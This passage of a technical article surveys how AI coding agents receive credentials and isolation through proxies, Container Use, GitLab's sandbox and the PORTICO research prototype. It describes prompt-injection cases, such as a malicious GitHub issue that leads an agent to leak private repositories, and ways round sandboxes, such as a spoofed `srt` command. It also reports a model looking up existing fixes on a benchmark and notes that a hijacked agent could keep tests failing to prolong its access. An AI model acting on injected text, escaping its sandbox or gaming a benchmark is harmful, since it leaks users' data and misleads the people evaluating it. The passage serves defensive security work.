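Passing a token as a variable improves on the inherited login only if the token allows less than the login does. A short lifetime also helps, but how much depends on how quickly thieves act. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested this by publishing 300 copies of an ordinary container image with decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic inside. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), half of the Amazon keys in the first 100 images were used within 51 seconds, and all of them within 15 minutes. A token that lasted an hour would still have been valid every time.

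However, about half of the network addresses that tried an Amazon key only checked whether it worked. The expensive misuse of the AI keys came about a month after the researchers published their last image, when someone used a single key to empty an OpenAI account in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys and that the buyers wait before using them. A token that expired after a day would have stopped working by then.

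Narrow permissions seem to have deterred thieves altogether. Nobody tried to use tokens with the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round, so the bots can apparently tell restricted keys from open ones. The keys were in public images that anyone could download, so the timings are weak evidence about a credential in a private container, which an attacker has to get into first.

Short-lived tokens are more work to set up. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a common method, in which the sandbox gets a signed statement of its identity and exchanges it for an access token that expires very soon. Many services don't accept such statements, so whoever runs the sandboxes has to build the exchange. The benefit is also easy to undo by accident. Thakker warns that the agent effectively holds a long-lived secret if the environment containing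 the short-lived token also contains a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens.

A service can also tie a token to a private key that stays with the harness, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. Silverlock recommends this in *The Agent Access Model*, but notes that under DPoP, the standard for it, the proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents. The harness therefore has to make sure that it sends the same request it approved.

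Long-lived keys still seem to be the norm for MCP servers. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, of which 88 per cent needed credentials. Fifty-three per cent used static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password. These figures count published servers, not users, so one popular server with OAuth could matter more than hundreds of obscure ones without it.

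Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9 per cent) were valid. Some of the invalid secrets may have worked when they leaked. The survey could not cover configuration files on people's own computers, where an agent with inherited access can read the secrets they contain.

### One task through three proxies

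Suppose the developer's agent has fixed the test and now has to push the branch `fix-test` to GitHub. Anthropic, Cloudflare and Docker all keep the GitHub token out of the sandbox, but their proxies check different things before adding it to a request.

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a cloud sandbox. When the agent runs `git push`, git logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential, then checks the push, including its repository and whether its branch is the one configured for the session. If everything matches, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

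These checks enforce the one-branch limit even if the code host can't issue a token that narrow. They should also stop the push to an attacker's repository, which the domain list in the worked example allowed. The proxy can't evaluate the code itself, so a malicious change pushed to `fix-test` would go through.

Cloudflare rents out sandboxes and lets customers write small programs, called outbound Workers, to check and handle the requests that leave them. When an agent pushes to `github.com`, the request leaves the sandbox without a token, and Cloudflare passes it to a function that the customer wrote for that host name. The function adds the token to the request's headers, the labelled fields at the start of a web request, and sends the request on.

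In Cloudflare's simplest example, the function only adds the secret to every request to `github.com`, whichever repository or branch it concerns. A customer who wants Anthropic's limits has to program them. But the function can use a different secret for each sandbox, and the customer can change the rules partway through a job. For instance, the sandbox might download its packages first and then lose access to the registry.

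Another of Cloudflare's examples blocks every request that doesn't use GET, the standard method for fetching data. This is a crude way to make access read-only. Git sends POST requests even when it downloads code from GitHub over the web, so the rule would break an ordinary `git clone`. Thakker also points out that a GET request can carry stolen data out in its URL.

Docker Sandboxes, the microVM product mentioned earlier, can run the agent on the developer's computer, with the proxy outside the microVM. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how the proxy handles a request. When the agent has pushed the branch and opens a pull request with GitHub's command-line tool, the tool's request contains a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, where the token should be. The proxy matches the request's domain to a service, here `github`, and looks up the token on the host, normally in the operating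 system's keychain. It then replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.

Docker's proxy chooses credentials by domain, so any limit on repositories or branches has to come from the token. In Docker's example, the developer has Docker run `gh auth token` on the host, which returns the token she already uses with GitHub's command-line tool. The agent can't read that token but can use it on every repository the token covers, which brings back much of the inherited access the sandbox was meant to remove. Service secrets are also available to all of her sandboxes unless she assigns them to one.

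Docker also offers an experimental type of secret for services that expect the credential somewhere other than a header. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to an approved domain. An agent could in principle post the placeholder in a comment and then read the real secret back, if the service stores what it receives and the proxy doesn't mask the secret in the reply.

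Pushes over SSH don't need the GitHub token. By default, Docker gives the sandbox access to the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. Any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in with a key it can't read.

Thakker warns that storing a secret in a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret and doesn't protect it. Cloudflare's proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, and Docker's runs on the developer's laptop, but in both cases a virtual machine separates the agent from the proxy. Thakker's warning applies fully to a developer who runs a proxy under her own account, next to an agent with no sandbox.

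### How a changed kit could redirect a key

Outside developers can publish kits, which are packages that set up Docker Sandboxes for a particular agent or tool. A kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each credential. The first time a user runs a third-party kit in Docker's newer format, she approves the credentials and their domains, and Docker records her approval in a file. According to Docker's documentation, the software prompts her again if a kit requests a domain that her approval doesn't cover. Kits in the older format get the credentials they list without this approval.

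Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found that it did not always do so. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, Docker's software checked on later runs only whether the developer had approved the service, and no longer compared the domains. An attacker who controlled an approved kit could publish an update that listed the attacker's own server as the place to send the developer's Anthropic key. The next time the developer ran the kit, the proxy would send the real key to that server without asking. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, says the flaw lets "a once-approved AI agent kit" send a real key to an attacker.

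The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. Thirteen service integrations shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

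The lack of confirmed attacks is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have had trouble noticing one. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request. A developer who checked them would have seen an ordinary permitted connection. The services' bills and usage records are a better place to look, and developers who find anything suspicious there should replace their keys.

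The developer approved a kit by name, and its contents later changed. Container images tagged `latest` have a similar problem. Since version 0.55.0, the proxy has sent a credential only to the destinations she approved, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing.

Even with the flaw, using the proxy left a developer's key no more exposed than passing it into the sandbox as a variable, where a malicious kit could have read it. But the proxy gave her reason to believe the key was safe, so she might have run kits she would otherwise have avoided.

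stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes two more flaws in how the product handled credentials, both from October 2026. One let code in the sandbox add a second credential in a different header. The service might then log the request in to the attacker's account and store the user's data there, as happened with Claude Cowork. The other arose because Docker's software treated capital and small letters in a host name as different when it decided whether to hide login tokens, while the network treats them as the same. By changing the capitalisation, code in the sandbox could receive the user's real tokens after a login.

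### The proxy as a confused deputy

A proxy with no bugs can still do harm with the credentials it holds. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Like Hardy's compiler, it acts for its caller with authority the caller lacks. A request the developer wanted can look identical to one caused by an injection when it reaches the proxy.

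Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a version of the same problem, in which an agent acts on outside text with the authority of the person who started the task. They argue that a valid credential isn't enough to authorize an action, and that the system should check each tool call against what that person delegated.

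Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker put a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue through GitHub's MCP server, then read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. Keeping the token secret would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to steal it. Nor would a rule limiting the agent's destinations, since the agent both read and published on GitHub. But a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

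Destination rules are more useful against the kind of redirection the Docker flaw allowed, because they keep a secret from reaching an unknown server. They do little when the attacker also has an account on an approved service, as PromptArmor showed with Cowork.

Per-agent identity lets a proxy apply different rules to different agents. A company might have one agent that sorts support tickets and another that changes its servers. If both use the same credential, a hostile ticket could lead the support agent to change the servers. If the proxy identifies each agent and gives it a separate credential, the support agent can only do its own job. Thakker would let it read the ticket queue and change only how tickets are routed and labelled.

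Scopes can also separate proposing a change from making it. In Thakker's scheme, the agent that works on servers can prepare a change and test what it would do, but the change must go through the same review as a human engineer's work before it is applied. A hijacked agent could still propose something harmful, and the reviewer would have to catch it.

These limits don't prevent an agent from misusing access that its task needs. An agent that has to read customer records and email customers can email one customer's records to another. Thakker would therefore require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted material sends data out or does anything consequential. For some jobs, this would bring back the frequent prompts that Claude Code's users stopped reading.

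Someone also has to define narrow scopes. Silverlock suggests writing a template for each kind of task and reusing it for every run. A template for reconciling accounts might let the agent read three database tables for ten minutes. Each run would get only the access that is both listed in the template and held by the person starting it. For repeated work, this partly answers the objection that nobody will write a new list for each task, but it helps less with a developer's one-off requests. Silverlock published the proposal on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells the kind of proxy it calls for, and supports it with a worked example rather than results from real use.

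### Whose name is in the log

When an agent on the developer's laptop uses her login, the code host's log shows only her name. Thakker would rule this out and give an agent doing a task for one person both its own identity and that person's. The agent could then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs would show both names. An agent that works for the whole company, such as the one sorting support tickets, would use only its own identity.

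The table shows how the same push might look in each kind of log. The entries are invented, but the fields on the right are among those Silverlock recommends.

| Field | Agent borrows her login | Log records both identities |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The developer | The developer |
| Agent | Blank | `test-fixer` |
| Task | Blank | Fix the failing test, run 41 |
| Action | Push to `fix-test` | Push to `fix-test` |
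| Checked by | The code host | The credential proxy, under the rules for this task |

The OAuth Token Exchange standard can carry both names. The harness or another trusted program trades one token for a narrower one that identifies the person and, in a field called `act`, the agent acting for her. If that agent passes work to another, nested `act` fields can keep the names of the earlier agents. This helps an investigator only if the service supports the standard and logs the names. Silverlock adds that existing methods handle one handover better than a long chain.

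A credential proxy can make it harder to trace a request to the agent that sent it. If every agent's requests carry the same token, they look identical to the service, and only the proxy can distinguish them. The proxy's log then has to record which sandbox sent each request and which credential the proxy added. Docker's log did not record the credential. A log with both details is better evidence than the agent's transcript, which the agent may be able to rewrite.

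An incident at Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes, shows that audit logs can fail to distinguish the use of a stolen credential from legitimate activity. Until a fix in spring 2026, Daytona's proxy passed a login credential into the sandbox, where code could steal it. According to Daytona (2026), the credential had all the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. The company fixed the flaw within five hours of the report, but acknowledged that its audit logs would have shown any misuse as ordinary activity.

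Recording both names would not show who wrote the instruction. If an injection led the agent to push malicious code to `fix-test`, the log entry would match the one for a legitimate push, including the task. An investigator could at least use the entry to identify which session to examine.

Ganesan proposes a separate program, the Agent Authenticator, that would hold the agent's keys in secure hardware and sign a record of each action it authorised or refused. Each signed request would include a fingerprint of the record so far, so the services receiving the requests would have evidence if someone later altered the record. The harness would still have to report actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, and the record would label them as reported by the harness. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

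## Container Use: a declared environment for every task

Container Use, an open-source tool from the software company Dagger, starts every task in a new container built from a written description. An agent's log is hard to interpret without a description of the machine the agent ran on. A colleague who reads that a test passed on Tuesday can't know which packages the developer's laptop had that day if nobody wrote them down.

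Solomon Hykes, who created Docker and later co-founded Dagger, released Container Use on stage at a conference in 2025. Dagger's launch post, *Containing Agent Chaos*, presents it mainly as a way for developers to run several agents at once without them overwriting each other's files. The post hardly mentions attackers, which helps explain some of the gaps in the design.

### A branch and a container for each task

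Container Use is an MCP server that runs on the developer's laptop. It gives her agent tools to create an environment, edit its files and run commands in it. Container Use's *Environments* (2025) describes the steps. When the agent starts on the failing test, Container Use makes a new git branch from her current one, with a random name such as `fancy-mallard`. It copies the branch's files to a separate folder, starts a container and puts the files inside. As the agent works, Container Use commits the changed files to the new branch and leaves the developer's own project folder unchanged.

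Container Use also writes git notes, which are text that git attaches to a commit without changing it. Some notes record the commands the agent ran and their output, and others record the container's state. AI Engineer's *Containing Agent Chaos* (2025), a write-up of Hykes's talk, explains that each action runs in a short-lived container whose state the tool saves afterwards.

The developer can read the log, compare the code with her own, or open a terminal inside the environment. According to Container Use's *Environment Workflow*, she can then merge the branch with the agent's history, apply the changes and write her own commit message, or delete the environment.

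In the worked example, a script in the container could plant a hook in the project folder that the container shared with the laptop. With Container Use, the hook would stay on the agent's branch until the developer accepted or checked out the work, and she could see it in the list of changes. The environment starts from the branch, so it should also lack any `.env` file that git doesn't track.

The file `.container-use/environment.json` describes the environment, and the developer can commit it so that her colleagues get the same setup. The table shows what the file can declare. Most of the examples come from Container Use's *Environment Configuration*.

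| Setting | Example for a Python project |
|---|---|
| Base image | `python:3.11` (the default is Ubuntu 24.04) |
| Setup commands, which run before the code arrives | Install a compiler with `apt-get` |
| Install commands, which run afterwards | `pip install -r requirements.txt` |
| Environment variables | `DEBUG=true` |
| Secrets | `API_KEY` |
| Services | A database in its own container |

The project's README also includes agent instructions in this list, but the configuration in version 0.4.2 has no field for them. Developers put them in a separate rules file, such as `CLAUDE.md`.

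Access to secrets in Container Use is explicit, because the developer grants a particular secret to a particular environment. Dagger claims that the agent can use a secret without the model seeing its value. But Container Use supplies the value inside the container, where a malicious install script could still use it, so this protection is weaker than a credential proxy.

The configuration file has no setting for which network addresses the agent may contact. The agent can also install more tools in its environment or change the base image. So the configuration describes what the agent starts with but doesn't limit what it can get later. The agent's changes to the configuration disappear with the environment unless the developer imports them as new defaults. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody wants to write lists, since the agent drafts the list and the developer only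 has to check it. However, she may approve it without checking, as people often do with permission prompts.

Dagger exaggerates when it calls the command log a "perfect audit trail". Container Use writes the log outside the container, so commands inside shouldn't be able to alter it, which makes it better evidence than the transcripts Li and colleagues could rewrite. But the log is stored in the developer's own account and covers only what the agent does through Container Use. Like Claude Cowork's log, it may miss what an install script does.

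The project looks dormant. mise's *container-use*, a statistics page from a software installation tool, lists 14 releases in 66 days, with version 0.4.2 still the newest in May 2026. Dagger's *container-use* (2025) dates that version to 15 August 2025 and labels it experimental and in early development. Dagger doesn't seem to have announced an end to the work, and Container Use still had a website in November 2026. The company still maintains the underlying engine, with a release as recent as September (Dagger, 2026).

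A team choosing a tool now should probably pick one other than Container Use. Docker, for instance, has an experimental file, `sbxenv.yaml`, that records a sandbox's agent, tools, resources and credentials so that a team can share them.

### A test that passes only on the laptop

Suppose the developer's project is in Python, and the failing test uses the PyYAML package to read a settings file. She installed PyYAML two years ago for something else, and nobody added it to `requirements.txt`, the project's list of packages. An agent on her laptop fixes the bug and the test passes, because Python finds her old copy of PyYAML.

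In a fresh container, the install command fetches only what `requirements.txt` lists. The agent makes the same fix, and the test stops with the error `No module named 'yaml'`. The code already needed PyYAML before the fix, so any colleague or production server without the package would have hit the same error. Adding one line for PyYAML to `requirements.txt` fixes it for everyone.

An agent might instead run `pip install pyyaml` in its container, see the test pass and report that it has finished. The package then exists only in that environment, and the test fails again in the next one. The developer can at least find the install in the command log. If she adds PyYAML to the Container Use configuration, new environments will have it, but colleagues who don't use the tool won't, so it belongs in the project's own dependency list.

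Services that run tests on a clean machine after every push have caught mistakes like this for years. With Container Use, the agent sees the error while it is still working and can fix it. The check depends on a fairly bare image, though. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the default image for Codex in the cloud, which comes with common languages, packages and tools preinstalled. That saves setup time, but a preinstalled package can hide a missing dependency, as the laptop did.

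### Why the same file can build different environments

Container Use recommends version tags over `latest` for custom images that change often, but a publisher can move a version tag too. For example, the publisher of `python:3.11` can point the `3.11` tag at a new image whenever a bug fix comes out.

A digest can't move. It is a fingerprint of the image's manifest, a short document that contains the fingerprints of all the image's layers of files. If someone changes one byte in one file, the fingerprint of its layer changes, and so do the manifest and the digest. A developer who requests `python@sha256:` followed by a digest gets that image or an error. (One digest can cover versions for several types of processor, so an Apple laptop and an Intel server may still run different programs.)

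The digest covers only what is in the image, not what the setup and install commands add later. Dagger's example includes `pip install pytest black flake8`, which specifies no package versions, so two people who build this environment a month apart may get different ones.

Lockfiles solve this for most packages. A project's dependency list might ask for version 2 or later of a package and omit that package's own dependencies. The package manager works out the full set of packages needed and records the exact version of each in the lockfile, usually with a hash of its contents. A `requirements.txt` file is equivalent only if it gives an exact version for every package in that set.

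People also have to install from the lockfile. *Environments*, documentation from the coding-agent company Warp, recommends fixing language versions in an image and packages in a lockfile. It contrasts `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lockfile lists, with `npm install`, which can install different versions over time. System packages from `apt-get` usually have no lockfile, so it is simplest to build them into an image and refer to the image by its digest.

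Frozen versions also miss security fixes until somebody updates them. The protection a lockfile gives depends on when it was written. One from before the Nx attack would have kept the malicious versions out, but installs using one written on the evening of the attack could have kept requesting them.

Dagger claims that an environment runs identically on a laptop and on a company's test servers. The steps are the same, but the packages they download can differ. Dagger saves the results of steps and reuses them, so one developer's laptop may still have packages from March while a colleague's first build downloads the June versions. The company added a lockfile to its engine in May 2026, nine months after the last Container Use release, so Container Use presumably doesn't benefit from it.

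Some things can't go in any of these files. A test may call an online service whose replies change, or a registry may delete a package.

### Rebuilding an environment and repeating a run

"Reproducible" can mean, from least to most demanding, that someone can rebuild the environment, rerun the agent's commands or get the agent to do the same thing twice.

| What to repeat | What to keep | What can still differ |
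|---|---|---|
| The environment | Configuration, image digest, lockfiles | Hardware, remote services |
| The commands | All of that, plus the command log and file edits | Anything that depends on the time or the network |
| The agent's run | All of that, plus the prompt, harness, model and settings | The model's choices |

Container Use helps most with the first two. Its README goes too far in stating that a developer can always reconstruct a container's state from the branch and its notes. The tool saves the state as a description of build steps, apparently without a full copy of the resulting files. On a machine without Dagger's saved results, the steps would have to run again, and any step that downloads something could produce a different result.

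Repeating the agent's run is much harder. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. So if an agent fixes the developer's test on Monday and fails on Tuesday, she can't conclude that anything in the container changed. She would need to run each version several times to find out.

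### How the environment changes benchmark scores

Benchmark designers have good reason to standardise environments, since they want to compare models rather than the machines running the tests. SWE-bench moved its testing into Docker containers in 2024, but some practical problems remained. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties.

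Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examined one part of the environment, the memory and processor time that a container may use. The study began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing up to 6 per cent of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

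Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed any container that went over it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers go over it temporarily. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate against the strict limit |
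|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased success by almost four points but reduced errors by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible before.

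In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before they have written any code for the task. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed. A memory limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher, as well as lower both scores.

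The six-point gap compares the two extremes, and few people would choose either. Across the moderate settings, scores differed by just under two points. On SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Scores moved in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic didn't test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks state both the resources a container is guaranteed and the limit at which it is killed, and that readers distrust leaderboard gaps below three points until they know the setups match. That seems right, especially since scores also vary between runs.

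Files and network access can matter far more than memory. Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding models, had an agent review runs on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. The reviewing agent judged that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix rather than working it out in 63 per cent of its successful runs. After Cursor sealed the projects' git history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

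The agents had unintended access to the answers through their environment. Losing that access may not explain the whole drop, since agents may also use the internet for ordinary documentation, and Cursor reports the two restrictions together. Still, Cursor published a larger drop for its own model than for a competitor's, which makes the result more believable.

A Container Use configuration doesn't record a memory limit, so an agent could succeed on one colleague's laptop and run out of memory on another's, even if both have the same configuration file, digest and lockfile.

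### Container tools next to host tools

Even a precise description of a container doesn't constrain what an agent does outside it. Container Use adds tools to Claude Code without removing the existing ones, including the shell that runs under the developer's account. Hykes demonstrated Container Use with Claude Code's permission prompts turned off. AI Engineer's write-up points out that isolating the development environment and restricting the agent's tools are separate steps, and Hykes had taken only the first.

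Container Use's *Agent Integration* covers 18 agents and mostly relies on a rules file to keep them in the container. The rule for Kiro, a coding editor, instructs the agent to use only environments for all file, code and shell operations, with "NO EXCEPTIONS". An instruction like this fails all of Li and colleagues' tests for a reference monitor.

Restricting the agent's tools is optional. For Claude Code, Dagger suggests a command that lists the Container Use tools as allowed, under the heading "Trust Only Container Use Tools". But allowing a tool in Claude Code normally means it can run without a prompt. If that is all the command does, the agent can still use the host shell if the developer approves a prompt, and many developers no longer read those prompts.

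The settings for Zed, another code editor, are stricter. They switch off the agent's own terminal and its tools for reading and editing files, so it has to use the container for that work. However, they leave on a tool for fetching web pages, which belongs to the editor, not the container.

If an agent runs a command on the host by mistake, the developer may not notice. The test passes because PyYAML is installed on her laptop, and the Container Use log has no entry for the command because it never went through Container Use.

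### A sandbox that failed with a warning

GitLab, a code host, had a different gap between what administrators declared and what ran. Its Duo Agent Platform runs agents as jobs on a machine called a runner, inside the open-source sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code. The sandbox blocks access to `~/.ssh`.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the container image must include the sandbox software, and that the job needs permission to create Linux namespaces, which restrict what a process can see of the machine. If either is missing, GitLab fails open by default, running the agent without the sandbox and putting a warning in the job's log. The agent can then reach any address the runner can, and the administrator's list of domains has no effect, although it still appears in the settings.

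A warning helps only if someone reads it. GitLab 19.6 introduced scheduled automations, which start agents in the background as often as every 15 minutes (GitLab, 2026), so one automation could produce 96 logs a day. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes these jobs as running "with full sandbox isolation", so someone who relied on it would have had little reason to open any of the logs.

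GitLab fails open so that agents can keep working when the sandbox can't start. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an outage one day in June, when agents in new projects with the default setup could not start because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection they needed. Failing open did not prevent that outage, presumably because the sandbox itself had started normally.

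GitLab made the opposite choice elsewhere in the same product. Its *Agent tool governance* describes rules for which tools an agent may use. If GitLab persistently can't determine those rules, it fails closed and gives the agent no tools, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

GitLab now lets administrators require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox can't start. Projects can't turn this requirement off, but they may be able to bypass it. GitLab checks for a command named `srt`, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so it could supply an `srt` that runs the agent without restrictions. GitLab acknowledges that the requirement can't guarantee isolation in these projects.

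The setup script runs outside the sandbox. GitLab warns that the script's environment contains an access token for the person who started the job. Anyone who can edit the file containing the script could therefore use a colleague's token the next time that colleague starts an agent in the project. GitLab recommends protecting the main branch against unauthorised changes to the file.

GitLab also suggests a firewall on the runner's host for jobs that may run without the sandbox. The firewall limits network access whether or not the sandbox starts, and a project can't replace it by supplying a different image.

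## PORTICO: access granted for one step and then withdrawn

A container, a token or a list of allowed domains usually stays the same for a whole task, even if the agent needs some of the access it provides only briefly. In the worked example, the agent might use the package registry for a minute to download a missing package, but it can still reach the registry half an hour later when it pushes the branch. If it reads a prompt injection in between, the registry is one more place where it could send data.

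*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives this leftover access its name. Authority lingers when an agent can still use it after finishing the part of a task that required it. The paper's research prototype, PORTICO, grants access for one step and then withdraws it. Cloudflare's customers can program something similar for network access, but PORTICO also covers files and commands.

Official advice has been moving in this direction. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It advises developers to scope an agent's permissions to its current task instead of a lasting identity, adjust them as the task changes, and require explicit authorisation for more access. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't explain how to work out the smallest set of permissions a task needs.

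### One file in four sets

PORTICO works from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a grant. In the paper's main example, the agent must add an optional timeout to a Python project. It starts in `src/api.py` and later has to pass the timeout on to `src/serialization.py`, which presumably converts data into a form the program can store or send.

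Santos-Grueiro sorts the actions an agent might take into four sets, each inside the one before.

| Set | An action belongs to it if | Reading `src/serialization.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The harness has a tool for it | Yes, because there is a tool for reading files |
| Reachable | The tool can get to the resource from where it runs | Yes, because the file is in the project |
| Admissible | The contract allows it now or could allow it later | Yes, because the contract lists the file as one the agent may request |
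| Currently executable | The agent had the access from the start, or a live grant covers it | Only while the grant lasts |

An SSH key outside the sandbox is in the first set but not the second. The file `notes/packaging.md` is in the second but not the third, because it is in the project but the contract forbids it. Containers and virtual machines control what the agent can reach. Within that limit, PORTICO manages which actions the agent can take at each step.

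### What PORTICO checks before an action runs

PORTICO describes each action with six fields. When the agent reads the serialization file, they are as follows.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `read_file` |
| Privilege | Read |
| Resource | `src/serialization.py` |
| Effect | Inspect code |
| Intent | Propagate the timeout |
| Phase of the task | Patch |

An allowlist that permits `read_file` permits it for all readable files. PORTICO uses six fields, so it can let the agent read one file but not another, or read a file while writing the patch but not later.

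Intent looks like the easiest field to fake, since a model can always claim a good reason. PORTICO therefore checks the stated intent against the contract, the phase, which PORTICO tracks itself, and a catalogue that maps each tool to its possible effects.

An action may run only if it passes this test:

`no global ban applies AND the phase is right AND (the access is initial OR a live grant covers it)`

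To use a grant, the agent must present a handle, such as `g0001:r1`, that PORTICO issued for a particular resource and type of access. The file's name alone isn't enough. PORTICO keeps its own record of what each handle permits and for which period, so the model can't expand a handle's permissions by altering it.

A handle is a capability in Miller and colleagues' sense, and probably fits their definition better than a folder selected in Claude Cowork or a token in a container. PORTICO also cancels a handle automatically when the agent no longer needs it, which is an advantage over the developer's token for `fix-test`.

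### The timeout task from start to finish

At the start, the agent can use `src/api.py`, its test file, and the command that runs that test. It first tries to read `notes/packaging.md`, which sounds relevant but isn't. PORTICO denies the request, and the agent's access doesn't change.

The agent then requests access to the serialization file. The contract has a rule for this, so PORTICO issues a grant. The grant only adds two handles to the options the model sees at its next step, one for reading and editing `src/serialization.py` and one for reading its tests. The agent then uses the first handle to read and edit the file.

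When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant and removes both handles from the model's options. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO rejects the request before anything happens to the file. A second attempt to read the packaging note also fails.

PORTICO closes a grant only after an event that the model can't declare on its own. This can be a test run that PORTICO started, a signal from the program managing the workflow, or a person's decision. If the model writes that it has finished the step, PORTICO logs the statement as untrusted text. Reopening a closed grant takes a new event of the same kind, so the model can't do it by asking again.

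A hijacked agent could still prolong the grant by leaving the code broken so that the tests kept failing. The grant would then last until the phase ended or one of the other events closed it.

Anything the agent reads while it has access also stays in its context after access is withdrawn, and the agent can repeat it wherever it can still write. PORTICO therefore protects better against later edits than against leaks of what the agent has already read.

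### Ten refused rereads and six blocked writes

To isolate the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same moments but never took any back. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model.

| Attempt after the grant has closed | Succeeded under PORTICO | Succeeded when grants never closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads a file | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
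| Fixed script writes to a file | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Scripted hijacked agent changes files or git data, or contacts a server | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder does the same after a planted instruction | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These scores mainly show that PORTICO works as designed, since the comparison system had no way to refuse reuse. Santos-Grueiro describes the fixed-script test as a check that the system follows its own protocol, and doesn't offer the two tests below it as estimates of how often attacks would succeed.

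The ten rereads also did little harm, because the agent had already seen the file and neither system broke the contract in those runs. The last row is more useful because a real model followed the planted instruction all six times when it still had the access, though the servers it contacted were stand-ins.

A second comparison tested whether hiding options from the model helps. Santos-Grueiro kept PORTICO's rules, grants and closures but let the model see a much wider range of actions it could propose. Over 20 runs (four tasks, repeated five times each), neither version let a forbidden action through. PORTICO refused 67 proposals, and the version with more options refused 84.

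That difference is weak evidence. It came entirely from failed runs, and only five of the 20 runs succeeded under each version. In a check on eight other tasks, the order reversed, with 48 refused proposals for PORTICO and 39 for the wider menu. A shorter menu may well distract a model less, but these tests aren't enough to show that it does.

Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with full access, an ordinary sandbox and a fixed allowlist in 17 scenarios that put tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. The agent violated the contract in every run with full access, 86 per cent of runs with the sandbox, 82 per cent with the allowlist and none with PORTICO. But the contract that defined a violation also set PORTICO's limits, while the sandbox and the allowlist did not use it. The comparison therefore shows that PORTICO enforced the contract, but doesn't test whether the contract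 set the right limits.

On 14 tasks in real Python projects, such as Flask and Requests, every arrangement, including full access, completed them all without a violation. PORTICO can evidently handle real project layouts, but there were no violations for it to prevent in these runs.

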